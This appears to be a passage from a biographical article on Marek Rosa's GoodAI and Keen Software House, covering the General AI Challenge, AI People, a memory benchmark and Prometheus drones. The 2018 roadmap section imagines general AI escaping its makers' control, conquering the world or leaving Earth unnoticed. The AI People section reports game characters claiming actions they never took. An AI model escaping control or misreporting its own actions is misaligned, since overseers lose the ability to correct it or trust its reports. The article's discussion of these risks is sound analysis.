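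More than 500 people registered, but the round received only 13 entries. No program passed the whole hidden series of tasks. Rosa (2017) announced that September, in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge*, that the jury had chosen no winner in either category. The jury split the $7,000 second prize for the best idea among four finalists: the former astronaut Dan Barry, the Microsoft engineer Andrés del Campo Novales, the physicist Andreas Ipp and the computer scientist Susumu Katayama. The finalist with the most points also received a graphics card from Nvidia. Because there were so few entries and the tasks were so unusual, the failure shows little about how hard gradual learning is in general. Rosa said the round would continue in 2018.

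### Round two and the prize money

The second round, "Solving the AI Race", ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018 and required no programming. Entrants could submit a policy, an analysis or a way of thinking about the problem, with a summary of at most two pages. In a statement reprinted in *GoodAI launches "Solving the AI Race" round of the General AI Challenge* (Danaylov, 2018), Rosa said the round was needed because governments and companies now treated AI as a strategic issue, but practical steps to make it safe and well governed were lacking.

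GoodAI received 59 entries, and its staff drew up an anonymous shortlist. GoodAI's *$15,000 of prizes for Solving the AI Race finalists* names the five judges: Rosa, Yampolskiy, the researchers Danit Gal and Virginia Dignum, and the investor Rodolfo Rosini. They gave each entry between 0 and 3 points for impact, feasibility, acceptance by those involved, ethical integrity and novelty. Rosa (2018) explained in *Solving the AI Race finalists* that the judges scored separately before they met, to avoid influencing each other.

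The list of winners on GoodAI's *Round results* contains a mistake. David Klimek appears there both among the top entries, at $3,000 each, and among the runners-up, at $2,000 each. That would bring the total to $18,000, when the round paid $15,000. The biography under his first listing describes the director of ALLFED, a charity concerned with food in disasters, who is David Denkenberger, another prizewinner. GoodAI evidently confused the two Davids. The list that prizewinner Worley (2018), in *Solving the AI Race Finalists*, posted the day after the announcement has six entries and adds up correctly:

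- The top prizes went to Kesavan Athimoolam, to Alexey Turchin and Denkenberger jointly, and to Ehrik Aldana.
- The runners-up were Klimek, Gordon Worley, and Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho jointly.

Several winners wanted to change the institutions around developers. Aldana wrote about coordination between countries, and Stuttard and Slabukho proposed a guild of AI engineers. Worley (2018) argued in *Avoiding AGI Races Through Self-Regulation* that an organisation run by developers could change their incentives to favour safety. The organisation would have to attract the developers most tempted to race, who have the least reason to join.

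The judges concluded that no entry offered a complete and robust solution. Rosa expected the next round to use measurable targets and to test how well the proposals held up. According to GoodAI's *Solving the AI Race*, five of the prizewinners discussed their ideas that August at a Prague conference that GoodAI helped to organise, on a panel with Ó hÉigeartaigh and officials from the United Nations and DARPA, the American defence research agency.

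There is no sign of a third round. GoodAI's *General AI Challenge* describes two rounds, and its total of 72 submissions equals the 13 from the first plus the 59 from the second. The documented cash prizes come to $22,000, less than 0.5% of the $5 million. Part of the gap is because nobody earned the main prize in round one, but paying every prize in both rounds would still have used only $65,000.

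### The 2018 roadmap

In September 2018, GoodAI returned to its imaginary company C1 in *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI*, which follows the company through three scenarios.

In one scenario, C1 builds general AI while rivals are close behind, grows anxious, releases it too early and loses control. Humanity cannot recover if the system improves itself very fast, but if it improves more slowly, C1 and the groups it has harmed may have time to form a safety consortium and regain control.

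In another scenario, developers take safety seriously but keep most of their research private. They may build trust through small joint projects and eventually form a worldwide organisation, "United AI", to develop general AI together. Otherwise they continue in secret, which could lead to a war between several general AIs, a stable balance or a monopoly. A monopolist might share the benefits, conquer the world or leave Earth unnoticed to explore the universe.

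In the most benign scenario, narrow AI gradually develops into general AI while companies learn to cooperate on safety. GoodAI noted that developers who work only on general AI might be left out of this cooperation. GoodAI was itself such a developer, since Rosa had refused to build the company around narrow products.

GoodAI concluded that a consortium should exist before anyone loses control, and called finding the right incentives one of the biggest remaining challenges. The Prague group had reached much the same conclusion 16 months earlier. The new roadmap describes the consequences of failure more vividly, but it gives no probabilities for its branches, so readers can't tell from it which branch most deserves attention.

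### Speed and safety

This work went on alongside a mission to build general AI "as fast as possible". Rosa argued for speed in *The 5 Million Dollar General AI Challenge is a Path to Human-level AI* (2017), writing that each day without general AI is another day of humanity's struggle with hard problems. A clock in GoodAI's office counted down to the arrival of general AI. In February 2017 it showed 3,482 days, which put the date at about the beginning of September 2026. Rosa treated the clock as a way to keep the team focused and said he did not know whether general AI would take 3 years or 30.

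In the same essay, he listed safety problems he had not solved, including how to postpone or stop a system's self-improvement once it has begun. A company that reached general AI before solving them would have to choose between waiting and going ahead.

Rosa came closest to answering this in the Tokyo report. He and his colleagues wrote that a race can develop whatever the motives of those involved, and their first example was a developer who wants to build AI as fast as possible to help humanity. That is almost word for word GoodAI's mission, so Rosa accepted that good intentions did not exempt his own company. Nor did its small size, because the report also acknowledged that a few key insights from a small group might prove decisive. He proposed guiding the race through trust and openness, but did not say there when GoodAI would slow down, or what it would do if a less careful rival were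 ahead.

A developer who only wants humanity to have general AI should not mind who builds it. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this means there is no enmity between teams (e = 0) and no reason to skimp on safety. The temptation to skimp returns once the developer trusts itself to use the technology well and distrusts everyone else.

In November 2026, leading AI companies proposed restraints on development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted companies to agree on limits they could exceed only with adequate safeguards. The 2017 workshops had focused on trust and incentives, and their proposals did not require any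 developer to slow down.

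## Language models, drones and the merger of the two companies

When Rosa founded GoodAI, he was not convinced that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, was the right route to general AI. He still had doubts after OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. GPT-2 is a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from text to predict and produce more text. GPT-3 changed his mind a year later. He described the change in *Games Might Filter Out the Need to Try Everything in Real Life* (2024), an interview with the games researcher Michal Kabát, where he said GPT-3 had shown that an LLM could generalise beyond its training data. His own team had not achieved this with Badger.

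Rosa told Kabát that GoodAI then moved its focus entirely to the new approach, but the move took about two years. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020. GoodAI's own timeline still lists a Badger paper for October 2021 and has no entry on language models until November 2022.

GoodAI now planned to build agents, programs in which an LLM chooses the actions, and give them long-term memory. As in Badger, the agent adapts through its memory while the model's weights stay fixed. But OpenAI and other companies had already paid for the expensive training, so GoodAI could start with a working model.

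### AI People

GoodAI's main use for these agents was a game, AI People. It grew out of an idea for a game about teaching non-player characters (NPCs), which software controls. Rosa (2024) wrote in his April announcement, *AI People*, that the team had settled on LLM-driven characters about three years earlier, after trying numerous prototypes.

The game writes a prompt that describes the scene, the characters, their biographies and any relevant memories. The LLM replies with the actions the characters should take, and the game carries them out. If an action fails, the game reports the error to the LLM, which proposes a correction. The game then stores new memories for later prompts. Another program, the "AI Director", steers the characters' behaviour towards a plot.

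A typical scenario had about five NPCs, because the models of the time could not support a large simulation. The characters also hallucinated. One might mention giving the player an item when it had not done so. Rosa argued that a game was a good place to work on such faults because mistakes there do little harm.

GoodAI released an alpha, or early test version, of AI People on 19 September 2024 to players on a waiting list. In *AI People Alpha Officially Released!* (2024), Rosa called it essentially a proof of concept. Players could write their own scenarios and personalities, but the scenarios had no end goals and sessions lasted ten minutes at most. Such short sessions left little use for long-term memory, and Rosa listed multi-day sessions as a future way to show its benefits. He predicted that within a few years nobody would want scripted stories or characters that cannot talk, think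 and learn.

A subscription cost $10 a month and included 1,000 credits, because the models ran in data centres and every response used computing power. Rosa hoped that a model running on the player's own computer would let GoodAI charge a single price instead.

Rosa wanted players to feel that the characters were "living, sentient beings". But when addressing whether they might suffer, the April announcement compared them to film characters, who seem alive but are imaginary. It argued that the NPCs run on a digital substrate and human consciousness on a biological one, but didn't explain why that difference would rule out experience. By September he was writing that such characters might one day become "our equals".

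Rosa told Kabát that one employee had found it hard to "kill" a character that behaved unexpectedly. He said people readily attribute intentions to objects, especially when they appear to have thoughts and opinions. This would explain the employee's reaction whether or not the character felt anything.

On 23 April 2025, GoodAI announced that it would close the game indefinitely from 30 April, a little over seven months after the alpha (*AI People*, 2025). It offered full refunds and said it wanted to make the game more engaging and meaningful.

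### Testing memory in a long conversation

GoodAI also built a test of the memory its agents needed. *Beyond Prompts* (Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues, 2024), which Rosa co-wrote, argued that most tests of language models covered one topic in one prompt, whereas people use chatbots in long conversations that change subject.

Their benchmark was a single conversation in which a program played the user and mixed many tasks, with trivia questions filling any gaps. The program might add toothpaste to a shopping list, tell a joke, announce a new favourite colour and return to the list. Later it would ask what was on the list, or which joke it had told a certain number of hours ago. There were 11 kinds of task, each repeated three times, and each kind was worth one point.

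The researchers varied the distance between messages of the same task from 2,000 to 500,000 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and a model's context window is the number of tokens it can process at once.

Mixing the tasks was enough to lower some models' scores. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, scored 8.2 out of 11 when each task came separately. It scored 1.9 out of 10 when the tasks were mixed, even though each task's messages were only 2,000 tokens apart and the model's context window was four times that size. GPT-4 turbo fell from 7.9 to 6.6. A few weaker models did slightly better on the mixed version.

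GoodAI's memory system searched a database of earlier messages for relevant passages and kept a page of notes permanently in the model's view. It mattered most once a conversation outgrew the window, as these scores out of 11 show:

| Model | Window (tokens) | 32,000 apart | 200,000 apart | 500,000 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 8,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 70B with memory | 8,000 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
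| GPT-4 turbo | 128,000 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 turbo with memory | 16,384 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 200,000 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus with memory | 16,384 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 6.1 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had no memory system, but its window held the whole conversation, and it beat every memory agent at 32,000 tokens and above. The conclusion by Castillo-Bolado and colleagues that models with short windows and a memory system do as well as, or better than, models with larger windows is therefore too broad. Gemini's margin at 500,000 tokens was about as large as the uncertainty in the scores, because there were only three repetitions. The experiments had already cost about $7,200, so more repetitions would have been expensive. All the models in the table date from 2023 or 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

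### The merger and Space Engineers 2

Rosa decided in 2025 to merge GoodAI into Keen Software House. He explained in *My review of 2025 & Plans for 2026* (2026) that he had been building the two companies side by side and now wanted "one company and one roadmap", with AI research going directly into the games and the drones. He had learned that he couldn't do everything at once, so he prioritized Space Engineers 2 and the drone project, Prometheus, while AI People was "paused, not cancelled".

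Rosa's five priorities for 2026 do not include general AI, although GoodAI still describes it as the company's long-term goal. GoodAI also still uses its own name, and on its website it calls Keen a sister company and lists Rosa as founder, chief executive and chief technology officer. At Keen he is founder, chief executive and creative director, the titles he used to sign a blog post in December 2024.

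Keen began selling an alpha of Space Engineers 2 on Steam on 27 January 2025. The game runs on VRAGE3, the third version of the studio's engine, and puts all blocks on a single 25-centimetre grid, so players can build in finer detail. At first it offered only free building. An update later that year added planets and an early survival mode, in which players have to find resources and complete contracts.

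Rosa's review gives these figures for the first week after that update:

- About 62,000 people played, most of them veterans of the first game.
- Up to about 6,500 played at the same time on release day.
- The average session lasted about 50 minutes, up from about 8.
- About 40% of newcomers came back the next day.

He also reported that Keen's Steam revenue had grown by roughly 50% over the year, mostly because of the sequel. He did not give the revenue itself or the number of copies sold. Keen had only begun selling the sequel that January, so some growth was to be expected. The longer sessions are better evidence that the survival update worked, though the data cover only one week.

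A day after releasing a teaser for the voxel engine VRAGE3, Rosa told Kabát that voxels no longer mattered for the future of graphics, because neural networks would probably generate all images in real time within five years.

His plan for 2026 was to add planetary water before NPCs and cooperative multiplayer, but the NPCs came first. Keen SWH's *Space Engineers 2 Alpha* (2026) lists every release up to October, and none is a water update. The first enemies on foot arrived on 19 October. According to *"Hostile Encounters" Update Live Now!* (2026), they patrol, take cover and warn each other of threats. They are harder to build than enemies in an ordinary shooting game because players can dig away the ground or demolish the building around them. Keen's developers used behaviour trees, which are branching sets of rules that programmers write in advance, for the enemies' combat moves. This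 makes the new NPCs much closer to traditional game characters than to those in AI People.

Rosa (2026) wrote in *Marek's Dev Diary* on 26 November that the first game also received three free updates in 2026, the last of which added armed NPCs. In the 3 December entry, he announced another update to Space Engineers 2 for 7 December that will give the enemies jetpacks and grenades.

### Players' objections to AI characters

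Rosa still wanted to create characters with goals, memory and personality. In his January review, he said he planned to start new prototypes during 2026, either inside Space Engineers 2 or as a small separate game. Several readers objected in the comments. One asked him not to throw away "years of good will" by putting such NPCs in the game, and another wanted no more "AI slop".

A third reader argued that the game should not depend on an internet connection and an outside company's model, and that current AI could not write compelling characters. This reader preferred characters written by people, but would welcome AI that made decisions for NPCs if it ran on modest hardware.

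No reply from Rosa appears under these comments, although he wrote in the same post that he reads them all. A handful of comments can't show what most players think, but the history of AI People supports the worry about outside servers, since nobody could play the game after GoodAI closed it. Running the models on players' own computers, as Rosa hopes to do, would address that worry but wouldn't satisfy players who prefer human writing.

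### How a Prometheus drone works

Prometheus grew out of GoodAI's work on LLM agents. In *Prometheus* (20 November 2025), Rosa reported that four engineers had spent four months building two prototype drones and a recharging dock. The drones fly indoors, where GPS does not work. Each uses SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) to map its surroundings while tracking its position in them.

When a reader asked how a model that works with text could fly a drone, Rosa answered that the drone sends the LLM a text description of what its camera sees, along with the goal. The LLM, which does not control the motors, returns a command such as take_off(), move_to(x, y, z), rotate(90) or land(), and a separate controller on the drone carries it out.

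If someone told the drone to search the second floor, for example, the model might choose which doorway to try next, and the flight software would get the drone there without hitting a wall. Because the controller keeps the drone steady in the meantime, the model doesn't have to decide quickly. But the model can use only what the description includes, so if the description omits a person lying behind a desk, the model can't take that person into account.

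Rosa presented the project under the slogan "No pilot. No GPS. No signal." At that point, however, the LLM ran in the cloud and the drone needed a fast connection to reach it. When another reader asked how this could work without a signal, Rosa replied that the goal was to run the model on the drone and that his team was working on a smaller one.

In April 2026 a drone flew into a building through a window, passed through smoke and narrow corridors, and flew out. GoodAI reported that people had directed it with a few mouse clicks. On 16 June GoodAI (2026) announced a second prototype, V2, and said it explores and scans by itself with "no signal required". The announcement does not mention a language model or where one would run.

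GoodAI's *Prometheus*, the project's web page, is inconsistent about where the language model runs. Its introduction describes an onboard model in each drone. But its roadmap, which already presents V2, describes a working prototype controlled by a cloud LLM and leaves onboard LLMs to the last of three phases. Most likely, V2 can map and navigate without a connection but still needs one for the language model.

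The swarm is also mostly a plan. GoodAI has had an LLM control one real drone, but has coordinated several drones only in simulation. The video on its page of drones helping firefighters is an AI-generated concept. GoodAI acknowledges other limits, including short flights and trouble with glass and heavy smoke.

### The planned company and its defence uses

While merging GoodAI into Keen, Rosa was preparing to spin the drone project out as a company called GoodAI Swarm Robotics. It would sell complete systems of drones and docks, and perhaps license the software to other manufacturers. In November 2025 he was looking for a founding chief executive to raise money and find customers. He was also seeking partners for trials, such as fire brigades, inspection companies and security firms.

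Little progress has been visible since then. Rosa wrote in January 2026 that Prometheus was moving into real pilot deployments. In June GoodAI still said it was "moving from prototype to real-world pilots" and looking for partners, but did not name any. Its project page no longer lists chief executive as an open position, but it does not name a chief executive.

The page describes Prometheus as "dual-use by design". GoodAI plans to start with rescue work and industry, but is open to defence uses that fit European security and democratic values. It lists defence and medical logistics in contested areas as possible uses, and invites investment from specialist defence funds.

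These uses do not conflict with the open letter on autonomous weapons that Rosa signed in 2017, since GoodAI does not propose to arm its drones. The company also promises to keep a human "in command", by which it means that people set goals and constraints while the drones work out the rest, possibly with no connection. An armed drone that was out of contact would have to wait for a person's approval or attack without it, contrary to the position Rosa endorsed in 2017. GoodAI has published no rule against building armed drones.

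Rosa's reasoning has changed more than his position. In 2017 he worried about cheap drones and supported a ban. GoodAI now advertises a low cost per drone, and in January 2026 Rosa wrote of its technology that "the only question is who builds it, and where". These views are compatible because drones that search buildings are not weapons. But a weapons maker could make the same argument against the ban he supported.

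### Europe, work and government

*Strong Europe* (Rosa, 2025), published on 12 February, called for a European army, less regulation, fewer layers of bureaucracy and a united Europe in place of "fragmented nationalist states". Rosa wanted the continent to stop depending on outside powers for its security and economic stability. The statement briefly lists his aims but gives no costs or plan for reaching them. In his January 2026 review, he said the statement was not party-political and presented Prometheus as a way to give Europe its own capability.

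Rosa's views on AI and society appear mostly in the 2024 interview. He told Kabát that AI would inevitably replace human workers, comparing them to horses, which could not compete with trucks. He argued that people who use AI tools will stay employable only until their own limits hold the tools back, and that competition will then force businesses to choose machines. He also saw a danger for businesses, because people without wages cannot buy their products. He said one possible outcome was "AI states" that provide for people without requiring anything in return.

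Rosa was also exploring whether AI could take over some functions of the state. In May 2024 he had opened a discussion about a "Society for Resilient Civilization", and he told Kabát that he was thinking of decentralised, democratically controlled systems with no single point of failure. He considered machines harder to corrupt or intimidate than people. He did not mind who or what ran the state, provided it was competent and transparent and gave people as much freedom as possible.

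Democratic control depends on voters who can supervise such a system, and Rosa had doubts about them. He said that strong democracies need citizens who are hard to manipulate, but that helping people become more resilient sometimes seemed to achieve too little for the effort. He said he would probably leave a society where manipulated voters kept choosing populists, or try to build a system of his own. He admitted that he did not know the best solution.

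Rosa thought that people might still pursue large aims, such as exploring the universe, if they kept control of AI "as a tool". Without that control, he feared they might sink into endless, empty experiences. In the same year, he also hoped that AI characters might become humanity's equals, which is hard to reconcile with keeping AI as a tool. GoodAI leaned towards the idea of equals in August 2026, when it published *The Society of AI Persons*, which argues that the way to a resilient civilisation is through the "co-evolution of humans and AIs".
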